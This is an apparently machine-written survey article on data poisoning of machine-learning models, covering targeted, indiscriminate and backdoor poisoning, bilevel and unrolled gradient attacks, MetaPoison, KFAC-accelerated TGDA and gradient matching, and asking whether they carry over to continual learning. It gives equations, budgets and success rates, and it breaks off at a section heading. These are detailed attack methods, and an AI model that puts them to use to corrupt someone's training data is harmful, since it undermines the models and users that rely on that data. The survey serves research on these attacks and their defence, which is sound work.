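# Batch data poisoning methods and whether they transfer to sequential learning

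## Poisoning, batch training and learning from a stream

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on the data serves the attacker's goal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, attributes this vulnerability to the cost of gathering and labelling data. Organisations that cannot afford this work collect data from outside sources, and an attacker may control part of those sources. In one real case the survey lists, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them. In another, extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as baby strollers for Jews, to corrupt Google's image search. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), a paper on poisoning models that keep learning, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues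 that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than 60 dollars.

Most poisoning methods assume that the victim trains a model on one fixed dataset, passing over it many times. But sensor networks, financial markets and health monitors produce data in sequence, and a model that learns from such a stream changes as the data arrives. Whether methods built for a fixed dataset still work on a stream depends on the attacker's goal and on exactly how the victim's model learns.

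### The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge

A spam filter makes a convenient example, and *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses it too. Suppose a mail provider trains its filter on messages that users have marked as spam or as wanted mail. A spammer who opens accounts can contribute marks and messages of his own, and there are three things he might be after:

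- **Indiscriminate damage.** The filter makes so many errors on ordinary mail that people stop using it.
- **A targeted error.** The filter lets particular messages through and treats all other mail as before.
- **A backdoor.** The filter lets through any message that contains a chosen keyword, the trigger, and works normally on mail without it.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks on image classifiers in which the trigger may be a bright sticker or a certain type of sunglasses.

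An attacker who wants indiscriminate damage has to change the model a lot, because its predictions must change over a good part of all possible inputs. A targeted attacker can leave most of the model alone but usually has to know in advance which inputs matter, and Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks fail without this knowledge. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and also, when the model is in use, to the input, in order to add the trigger.

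Poisoning attacks differ in whether the attacker can change labels. In a label-flipping attack, the spammer marks wanted mail as spam. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the inputs and every label stays correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change. Liu and Ditzler, for instance, require the perturbation $\delta$ to satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

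The poison budget is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* asks how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data could raise the test error by 10%. Budgets for a fixed dataset and budgets for a stream are not directly comparable. If a stream has five equal parts, 5% of one part is 1% of the whole. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, argue that a single supplier can hardly poison most of a large fixed dataset but might well supply and poison all of one small part of a stream.

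The last variable is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's parameters, a grey-box attacker only its architecture (the layout of the network), and a black-box attacker neither. White-box access is rare in practice, but researchers study it because it shows the worst case and because other attackers can imitate it by training their own surrogate model, computing the poison against that, and hoping that it transfers to the victim. Most black-box poisoning works this way, according to Cinà and colleagues. "Black-box" refers to the attacker's knowledge of the model, not necessarily of the data. Liu and Ditzler's black-box attacker, for example, cannot see the victim's training set but has a separate sample from the task under attack to train the surrogate on.

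### Batch, online and continual learning

In batch training the learner has the whole dataset at hand from start to finish. It draws a small group of $B$ examples, computes how the loss $\ell$ (a measure of the model's error) changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

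Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\eta$ the step size. An epoch is one pass over the full dataset. After $E$ epochs, every example, poisoned or clean, has contributed to $E$ updates.

Online learning applies the same update to examples that arrive one at a time or in small groups, and it uses each example for only one update.

Continual learning adds a further difficulty because the data distribution changes during training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream, written as a sequence of "experiences" $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_N$. The learner has free access to the current experience and none to the others, except for what it has kept in a memory buffer. In the standard experimental setting, each experience is the complete training set for one task, with a marked boundary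 before the next. A "task-free" stream has no such boundaries, and the mixture of tasks shifts gradually. The practical reason for continual learning is to avoid the cost of retraining. Companies tend to retrain large networks from scratch when new data comes in, because training on the new data alone ruins what the network could do before.

The usual test bed is split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images per digit. The split version divides it into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. The difficulty depends on what the network must answer at test time, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings on that basis.

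In task-incremental learning, the network knows which task an image comes from, so on split MNIST it only has to choose between two digits, such as 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change; for example, the network has to tell even digits from odd ones without knowing the task. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all ten digits, including pairs such as 1 and 2 that never appeared together in training.

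Authors do not always use these names the same way. Liu and Ditzler, for example, use "task incremental" for a set-up in which the network predicts classes without knowing the task. Under the definitions above, that looks more like class-incremental learning. When two poisoning papers report different damage, a difference like this may be part of the reason.

### Forgetting, and three ways to limit it

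A network trained on one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones quickly and almost completely, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on task B moves the parameters to values where the loss on B is low, and nothing keeps them near the values that worked for task A. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that the many small changes do not mostly cancel out, as early researchers had hoped they would. The same network learns both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

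The opposite failure is a network that retains old tasks but learns nothing new. Stability is the ability to retain earlier tasks, plasticity is the ability to learn later ones, and improving one often reduces the other. A network with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one with the figures reversed, so attacks on stability and attacks on plasticity can produce identical averages. An attacker can also try to make a model forget one earlier task, which fits none of the usual three goals exactly because it harms every input of that task and may leave other tasks almost unaffected.

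**Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)** protects old tasks by making important parameters hard to move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). For two tasks, A and then B, the learner minimises the following loss, in the form that *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

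Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of parameter $i$ at the end of task A. $F_i$ is an entry of the Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change in that parameter affects the network's output on task A. The penalty works like a spring on each parameter, stiffer the more task A depended on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the overall stiffness. EWC stores no old examples. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri et al., 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

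**Replay from stored examples** keeps a small buffer of old data and mixes it into the training data for each new task, which approximates the interleaving that prevents forgetting. iCaRL, a 2017 method, replays its stored examples during training and also uses them to classify. It assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples are closest to it on average, measured in the network's internal features.

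**Generative replay** replaces the buffer with a second network, which the learner trains to imitate each task's data. The learner later trains on those imitations. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) studies a version in which the learner generates synthetic examples of all earlier tasks, trains the classifier on these together with the current data, and then fits a new generator to the current data. Any poison in the current task therefore reaches both the classifier and the generator.

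van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, ran these methods on split MNIST in all three settings, 20 times each. The figures are average test accuracies over the five tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
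| iCaRL (2,000 stored images) | – | – | 94.6 |
| Training on all tasks so far | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

A network scores 20% in the last column when it classifies the latest pair of digits correctly and gets the other four pairs wrong. EWC does no better than that, although it nearly solves the task-incremental version. An attacker who makes an EWC learner forget in the class-incremental setting has achieved very little, since the learner would have forgotten anyway. An attack result is informative only when compared with the clean accuracy of the same method in the same setting. Van de Ven and Tolias caution that MNIST images are easy to generate, so generative replay may look better here than it would on harder data.

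### Two meanings of "seen once"

A continual learner described as seeing its data once may use a poisoned example in one update or in many (about 20 to 200 in the experiments described below), because papers use the phrase in two senses.

In the strict sense, learning from a stream means online learning, in which each example produces a single update, $-\eta\nabla_\theta \ell(x, y; \theta_t)$, computed at the model's current parameters $\theta_t$. The same poisoned example would therefore move the parameters in a different direction if it arrived a little earlier or later. The clean examples that follow may reverse its effect.

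The looser meaning is that each *task* comes once. Its data disappears when the task ends, but until then the learner can train on it any number of times. Most continual-learning experiments work this way. Kang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on each split-MNIST task and for 50 on each task of split CIFAR-10, a similar division of a set of small colour photographs. Pawlak and colleagues trained for 200 epochs per task on CIFAR-10. The comparison in the table above used 2,000 updates of 128 images per task, or about 21 passes over the roughly 12,000 images in a task. Liu and Ditzler call continual learning "an intersection of online and offline learning", because tasks arrive in sequence while the model trains offline on each.

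Repeated passes depend on task boundaries, because someone has to divide the stream into tasks and keep the current task's data until training on it has finished. Van de Ven and Tolias note that when tasks blend into each other, neither multiple passes nor randomly drawn groups of examples are possible. Some researchers combine a sequence of tasks with a single pass over the data, usually under the name "online continual learning", though van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi warn that definitions of the term vary. Replay makes the distinction between single-pass and repeated training less clear, since a poisoned example in the replay buffer keeps producing updates long after its own task is over.

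An attacker who starts from a batch method has a much easier job under the looser meaning. Within one task, the victim is close to an ordinary batch learner that starts from inherited parameters and adds a penalty or some replayed data to its loss. Poison in the task's training set therefore gets dozens or hundreds of updates. The attack is harder across tasks, because the attacker may want to damage a task whose data has already gone or has not yet arrived. Under the strict meaning, the poison does not get repeated updates either.

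An attack that succeeds against a 200-epoch continual learner is therefore weak evidence about an online learner, and there are still too few studies to make up for this. Pawlak and colleagues list only six earlier poisoning attacks on continual learners, and four of those assume access to the trained model. Learners that take a single step on each example need to be considered separately from learners that train at length on each task before losing access to its data. For each kind, the question is which batch methods work and how much poison, computation and knowledge of the victim they need.

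## Bilevel attacks that differentiate through the victim's training

An attacker who poisons training data never touches the model itself. Changing a pixel in a training image matters only through what the victim's training makes of it, so an attacker who wants to choose the pixel well has to predict how the training will come out. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

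$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(D_p)\in\arg\min_\theta\, L_{\text{train}}(D_c\cup D_p;\,\theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $\theta^*$ denotes the parameters that minimise the victim's loss on the combined data. $L_{\text{atk}}$ measures the attacker's success. For indiscriminate damage, it is the loss on the attacker's clean validation examples. For a targeted error, it is minus the loss on the target input, computed with the attacker's chosen wrong label. BrainWash, an attack on continual learners, starts from the same formulation.

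Trying out poisons at random would require a full training run per trial. The attacks below instead use a gradient to optimize the poisons, and they differ mainly in how they compute it.

### The implicit gradient

Let $z$ stand for whatever the attacker can adjust, for example the pixel values of one poisoned image. The attacker needs to know how $\theta^*$ moves when $z$ moves. If the victim trains until its loss reaches a minimum, the gradient of that loss is zero there:

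$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(z, \theta^*(z)) = 0$$

This holds for every $z$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $z$ is zero too. Since $z$ appears twice, once directly and once through $\theta^*$, that derivative has two terms:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta z} L_{\text{train}} + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dz} = 0 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dz} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta z} L_{\text{train}}$$

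The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta z} L_{\text{train}}$ measures how hard a change in the poison pushes on the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and it measures how stiffly the training loss resists the push. The chain rule then gives the attacker's gradient:

$$\nabla_z L_{\text{atk}} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta z} L_{\text{train}}\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}$$

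A model with a single parameter shows all of this in small numbers. Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, by minimising $\tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$. The clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give a slope of 1. The attacker adds a poison at (1, 0), and the slope becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{1+4+0}{1+4+1} = \frac{5}{6}$$

If the poison's label is $y_p$, the gradient of the training loss is $6w - 5 - y_p$, so the Hessian is 6 and the mixed derivative is $-1$. The implicit gradient is $-\tfrac16\cdot(-1) = \tfrac16$, so the slope changes by 1/6 for each unit of the label. Moving the label from 0 to $-1$ therefore lowers the slope to 4/6, and refitting the line gives the same value.

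The label is an easy case because the slope depends on it linearly. If the attacker moves the poison's input and keeps the label at 0, the slope is $5/(5+x_p^2)$. The gradient at $x_p = 1$ is $-5/18$. Extrapolating from it gives a slope of 0.28 at $x_p = 3$, but the true value is 0.36. Attackers therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

The derivation sets the victim's gradient to zero, so it is valid only for a victim that has converged. If training stops early, the final parameters also depend on the starting point, the step size and the number of steps, which the formula omits. The Hessian must also be invertible, and it is not when the parameters can move in some direction without changing the loss.

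### One poisoned point against a support vector machine

Support vector machines meet these conditions well enough for the method to work. They separate two classes with the widest margin possible, and their training problem is convex, so every minimum is a global one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) derived the implicit gradient for them in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. At the solution, each training point lies on the margin, violates it, or lies beyond it. As long as no point moves between these three groups, a small movement of the poison shifts the boundary smoothly, and the attacker can find the shift by solving a linear system.

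The attacker first copies a point from one class and flips its label. The attacker then moves this copy a small fixed distance along the gradient of the validation loss, solves the victim's training problem again, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The attacker is assumed to know the learning algorithm and the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic.

They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Optimising the image raised the error much more than flipping its label alone. It also visibly changed the image, for example by straightening the lower part of a 7 to resemble a 1. The error kept growing as they added more poisoned images, though it varied a lot from run to run.

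This is a very large effect for a budget of about 1%, but the victim was easy to attack. It had 784 input features and only 100 training examples, so the clean data only weakly constrained the decision boundary.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) presents the attack again and adds that poisoning can also target adaptive or online classifiers. The implicit gradient is valid for classifiers that solve the whole training problem again whenever data arrives. Its derivation does not apply to a classifier that takes one gradient step per example, because that classifier is not at a minimum.

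### Unrolling the training run

The implicit gradient is hard to use on neural networks even in batch training, because training usually stops before it has fully converged and the Hessian is very large. Inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is small by modern standards, the Hessian has about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid writing out the matrix, but they still assume that the victim has reached a minimum of its training loss.

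Unrolling drops that assumption. The attacker treats the victim's training as a fixed number of update steps, $T$, and differentiates through those steps. In the regression example, suppose the victim starts at $w = 0$ and takes gradient steps of size 0.1 on all three points together. Each step is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,(6w_t - 5 - y_p) = 0.4\,w_t + 0.1\,(5 + y_p)$$

After one step, the slope changes by 0.1 per unit of the poison's label. After two steps it changes by $0.1 + 0.4\times 0.1 = 0.14$, and after ten by almost 1/6. The implicit formula gives 1/6, so it would overstate the poison's effect on a one-step victim by two thirds. More generally, unrolling infinitely many steps near a well-behaved minimum gives exactly the implicit gradient. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) present this result in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* and credit it to Lorraine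 and colleagues (2020).

The factor of 0.4 matters for learning from a stream because it is the share of any earlier change in the slope that remains after one more step. In batch training, the poison changes the slope again at every step, which offsets this decay.

The practical obstacle to unrolling is memory, since ordinary backpropagation through $T$ steps requires the parameters from every one of them. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided storing them by running gradient descent in reverse. Starting from the final parameters, the attacker reconstructs each earlier set in turn and updates two running quantities along the way:

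$$dz \leftarrow dz - \eta\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta z} L_{\text{train}}\big)^{\top} d\theta, \qquad d\theta \leftarrow d\theta - \eta\, H\, d\theta$$

The first quantity, $dz$, starts at zero and adds up the poison's contribution from every step. The second, $d\theta$, starts as $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}$ and tracks how much a small change to the parameters at each step would have changed the attacker's final loss. The method needs only Hessian-vector products, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to $T$.

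Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled between 60 and 200 training steps in their main experiments. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data pushed the error up to 30% for two linear classifiers and up to 25% for a small neural network with ten hidden neurons. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier. When the attack aimed only to get 8s classified as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

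They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 increased its error slightly, but not significantly, while the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Poison computed against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, so using the simpler model as a surrogate did not help the attacker.

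One of the paper's motivating examples, the malware detector PDFRate, is sequential. It lets users correct its decisions and could learn from false corrections. All of the paper's experiments, however, use victims that train on a fixed dataset.

### MetaPoison: two steps and many surrogates

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, unrolled only two training steps, compared with the 200 that had barely affected a convolutional network. Unlike Muñoz-González and colleagues, they aimed for a targeted error on one chosen image. They also wanted the poison to work on networks that start from random parameters the attacker has never seen.

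The attacker picks a target, say a particular photograph of a bird, and wants the victim to label it "dog". The poisoned images are photographs of dogs, correctly labelled, with small changes in pixel values and colour. Starting from some surrogate parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker looks two training steps ahead and then adjusts the poison $X_p$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1), \qquad X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

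$L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network classifies the bird as a dog, and $X_p$ enters through $L_{\text{train}}$ in both steps. Unrolling all of training in this setting would take around 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues argue that the early steps provide most of the useful gradient and that each additional step adds numerical error. They also found that poison tuned to one surrogate network overfits to that network at that epoch and fails on a newly initialised one.

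To reduce overfitting, the attacker keeps an ensemble of 24 surrogate networks at staggered stages of training, one after its first epoch, another after its second, and so on. Each update to the poison uses the gradient averaged over all 24. Between updates, each surrogate trains for one more epoch, and any that reaches the end of the range restarts from new random parameters. The poison must therefore push a network in the right direction both early and late in training. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one GPU.

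Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained each victim from scratch for 200 epochs and counted a success only if the victim gave the target the label they wanted. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. For a ResNet20 network, it was 72% on the bird-to-dog task. The success rate fell steeply when the poisoned share was cut from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. Accuracy on other images hardly changed until the poisoned share reached 10%.

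These budgets are much larger as a share of one class than as a share of the whole dataset. All the poison comes from the dog class, so a budget of 1% of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the dog images. In another experiment, the attacker altered images of birds so that the network would fail to recognise a particular bird. This worked in all 20 victims, but the budget was 10% of the dataset, which is every bird image in the training set.

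The poison also worked on victims that differed from the surrogates. Poison made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, though poison made on those architectures could be much less effective against ResNet20. Changing the victim's learning rate or batch size, or randomly cropping and flipping its images, reduced success only somewhat. On Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides the network and its training settings, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of attempts when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned.

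The attack needed far fewer poisoned images when the victim was fine-tuning a network whose starting parameters the attacker knew. About 25 out of 50,000 images, or 0.05%, were enough for a 100% success rate. A continual learner also begins each new task from existing parameters, so an attacker who has seen them might need far less poison than one attacking a model trained from scratch.

The staggered surrogates also look useful against a model that learns from a stream, because the attacker may not know how far the model has trained when the poison arrives. But Huang and colleagues did not test poison that the victim trains on only once, and their from-scratch victims trained on each poisoned image 200 times.

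### Damaging a whole neural network

MetaPoison changes the label a model predicts for one image. Lowering a neural network's overall accuracy has proved harder. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Lu, Kamath and Yu, introduces an attack for this purpose called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). The attacker and victim alternate updates. The victim lowers its training loss, and the attacker raises the validation loss using a gradient that accounts for the victim's expected response through the inverse-Hessian term derived above. TGDA produces thousands of poisoned points in one pass, whereas earlier methods optimised them one at a time or in small sets. Lu and his co-authors describe the poisoned points as visually indistinguishable from clean data.

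The inverse Hessian still takes the most computation. The attacker needs only its product with one vector and can approximate this product iteratively. On a neural network the approximation converges slowly, because the loss curves very sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. A cruder option replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to unrolling a single training step and ignores curvature.

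Liao and colleagues use an approximation between these two, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC). It treats each layer of the network separately and approximates that layer's curvature by combining two small matrices, $A$ and $B$. $A$ records how the layer's inputs vary together and $B$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The combination is a Kronecker product, which has a convenient inverse:

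$$(B\otimes A)^{-1} = B^{-1}\otimes A^{-1}$$

For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 6 billion entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 625,000. Liao and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonals to keep the inverses stable. As is usual with neural networks, they compute the gradient at the victim's current parameters without waiting for convergence, so the condition behind the implicit formula holds only approximately.

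The poisoning experiments use TGDA with its Hessian computation replaced by KFAC. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into poisoned images, and the victim takes 20 updates for each generator update. Afterwards, a new victim trains on the clean data plus the poison. The table shows the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, at a 3% poison ratio, averaged over five runs. BOME is a competing bilevel method that uses no second derivatives.

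| Victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Label flipping | BOME | TGDA | TGDA with KFAC | Hours, TGDA | Hours, with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34 | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30 | 0.17 | 2.15 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

KFAC made the attack between 1.7 and 2.7 times as damaging and cut its running time by almost half or more. Earlier attacks were therefore weak partly because of poor gradients, and better gradients may raise these figures further. Still, the strongest result is a loss of 5.4 points for 3% poison, on a linear model. The convolutional network is also weak, with only two convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of 64%, so we can infer little from the table about how a strong image classifier would fare.

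### Why small budgets do modest damage

Lu, Kamath and Yu had hoped for more. They wrote that a given fraction of poison should ideally cause a drop in accuracy far larger than the fraction itself, as seems possible in simpler settings. The condition that defines a converged victim helps to explain the shortfall. Let $\rho$ be the poisoned fraction of the training set, and let $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ be the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples. At the victim's minimum they cancel:

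$$(1-\rho)\,\bar g_c(\theta^*) + \rho\,\bar g_p(\theta^*) = 0$$

When a model does badly on clean data, the clean examples will usually pull its parameters back towards better values. To keep the parameters where they are with $\rho = 0.03$, the average poisoned example has to pull about 32 times as hard as the average clean one.

In linear regression this is easy if the attacker can place the poison anywhere. Moving the poison in the example from (1, 0) to (10, 0) drops the slope from 0.83 to 0.05, so one extreme point nearly flattens the line. Biggio and colleagues had the same problem with their linear classifier. The validation loss could grow without limit, so they had to restrict how far the poisoned point could move. Pixel values have a fixed range, which removes most of this leverage.

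Poisoned examples can also lose their influence on a neural network during training. With enough parameters, the network can fit them individually while leaving its other predictions mostly unchanged, and once it fits them well, they produce almost no gradient. A linear model can't fit them separately in this way, so it has to compromise between the poisoned and clean data throughout training. This is probably a large part of why ten poisoned images had so little effect on the convolutional network of Muñoz-González and colleagues.

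Liao and colleagues likewise conclude from their table that more complex models are less vulnerable. More complex models do lose fewer points of accuracy, but on MNIST their error grows by a larger factor. KFAC poison triples the error of the fully connected network, from about 2% to 6%, and raises that of logistic regression by a factor of 1.7. Which model is more robust therefore depends on which measure matters to the victim.

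Targeted attacks avoid most of this difficulty because they need to change the prediction for only one image, and the clean data may barely constrain that prediction. Indiscriminate attacks have to overcome the clean examples' influence on predictions for almost all inputs.

A bilevel attack can do more damage when there are no clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones. Liao and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10 by up to 25 of the 255 brightness levels, and the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a much stronger network than the one in the table, fell from 92.4% to 42.3%. Someone who supplies a whole task in a stream could likewise alter every image in it. But error minimisation, which optimises the alterations directly without solving a bilevel problem, lowered accuracy further, to 32.7%, and took less than half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for the bilevel attack. Gradient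 matching is also faster because it doesn't differentiate through the victim's training.

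## Gradient matching, feature collision and other shortcuts

The simplest way to make a model misclassify a particular image is to add that image to the training set with the wrong label. A large network usually fits its entire training set, so it learns the wrong label too. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who controls the labels can do this. The attack requires no gradients or knowledge of the network.

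Label flipping is less useful for causing general damage, and in the comparison by Liao and colleagues it barely affected the two neural networks. Anyone who checks the labels can also spot it, and many attackers don't control the labels, because they post images online and whoever collects the images labels them. Gradient matching and feature collision are both meant to produce the effect of a wrong label using correctly labeled images.

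### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, start from what a mislabelled target does during training. Let $x_t$ be the target image and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants for it. At each step, the mislabelled target contributes the gradient

$$g_{\text{adv}} = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta)$$

and a step against this gradient makes the wrong label more likely. If some correctly labelled images had the same gradient, training on them would have the same effect. An exact match throughout training is out of reach, because gradients change greatly in size as training goes on. The attacker therefore matches only the direction, by minimising one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

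$$\mathcal{B}(\delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $P$ is the number of poisoned images and $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$, with $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

Suppose the network has two parameters, the attacker's gradient is (3, 4) and the poison's gradient is (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their inner product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the poison moves the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03). To first order, this changes the attacker's loss by 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24. A step on the mislabelled target itself would lower the loss only slightly more, by 0.25.

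The clean images in the victim's batch can undo the effect. If they add a gradient of (−2, −2), the total is (2, 1) and the attacker's loss falls by only 0.10. If they add (−4, −4), the total is (0, −1) and the loss rises by 0.04.

Geiping and colleagues turn this into a condition on the victim's step size $\alpha$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $\gamma$ its angle to $g_{\text{adv}}$, and $K$ a bound on how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. Then

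$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \;\le\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma + \alpha^2 K \|g\|^2$$

The attacker's loss is therefore certain to fall if $\alpha K < \cos\gamma\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|/\|g\|$. In the example without clean images, this holds for any $K$ below 96. If the angle stays safely under 90 degrees at almost every step and the steps stay small enough, the victim ends up at a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero.

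This argument requires the gradients to align at every step of the victim's training, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of parameters. The victim starts from random parameters and passes through many others, and no theorem guarantees that the alignment carries over. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured it in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. On clean data, the victim's gradients pointed away from the attacker's, so ordinary training worked against the attack. With poison in the data, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed positive throughout training. Even if the alignment holds, the argument only guarantees that training approaches a point where the attacker's loss has zero gradient, and the loss can still be high there.

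The attacker needs one network trained on clean data, which can be a public download, and keeps its parameters fixed. To get an otter classified as a Labrador, the attacker takes $P$ correctly labelled photographs of Labradors and gives each a random perturbation within the bound. At each step, the attacker randomly shifts, crops and flips the images, as the victim's training is likely to do, then computes $\mathcal{B}$ and adjusts the pixels to lower it. The attacker runs these steps 250 times from each of eight random starting sets of perturbations and keeps the set that reaches the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

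Gradient matching doesn't simulate training steps, and the attacker doesn't need the clean part of the victim's dataset. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, the unrolling attack with 24 surrogates, takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, while optimising their own poison takes about as much as one epoch. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they estimate more than 500 GPU days for MetaPoison and less than four GPU hours for gradient matching.

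The experiments used CIFAR-10, with ten randomly chosen targets and eight new victims for each. The victims trained from scratch for 40 epochs, so every poisoned image took part in 40 updates. With 1% of the data poisoned and $\epsilon = 16$ (out of 255 brightness levels), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Poison made without the random shifts and flips always worked on victims that did not augment their images, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that did. Including the shifts and flips raised that success rate to 91%.

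On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of 0.05% and $\epsilon = 8$. As with MetaPoison, all the poison comes from one class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the attacker altered about half the images in an average class. A test against Google's Cloud AutoML used one target, a budget of 0.1% and a much looser bound of $\epsilon = 32$. One of five trained models gave the target the attacker's label, and the other four ranked that label among their top five.

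### Feature collision and polytopes

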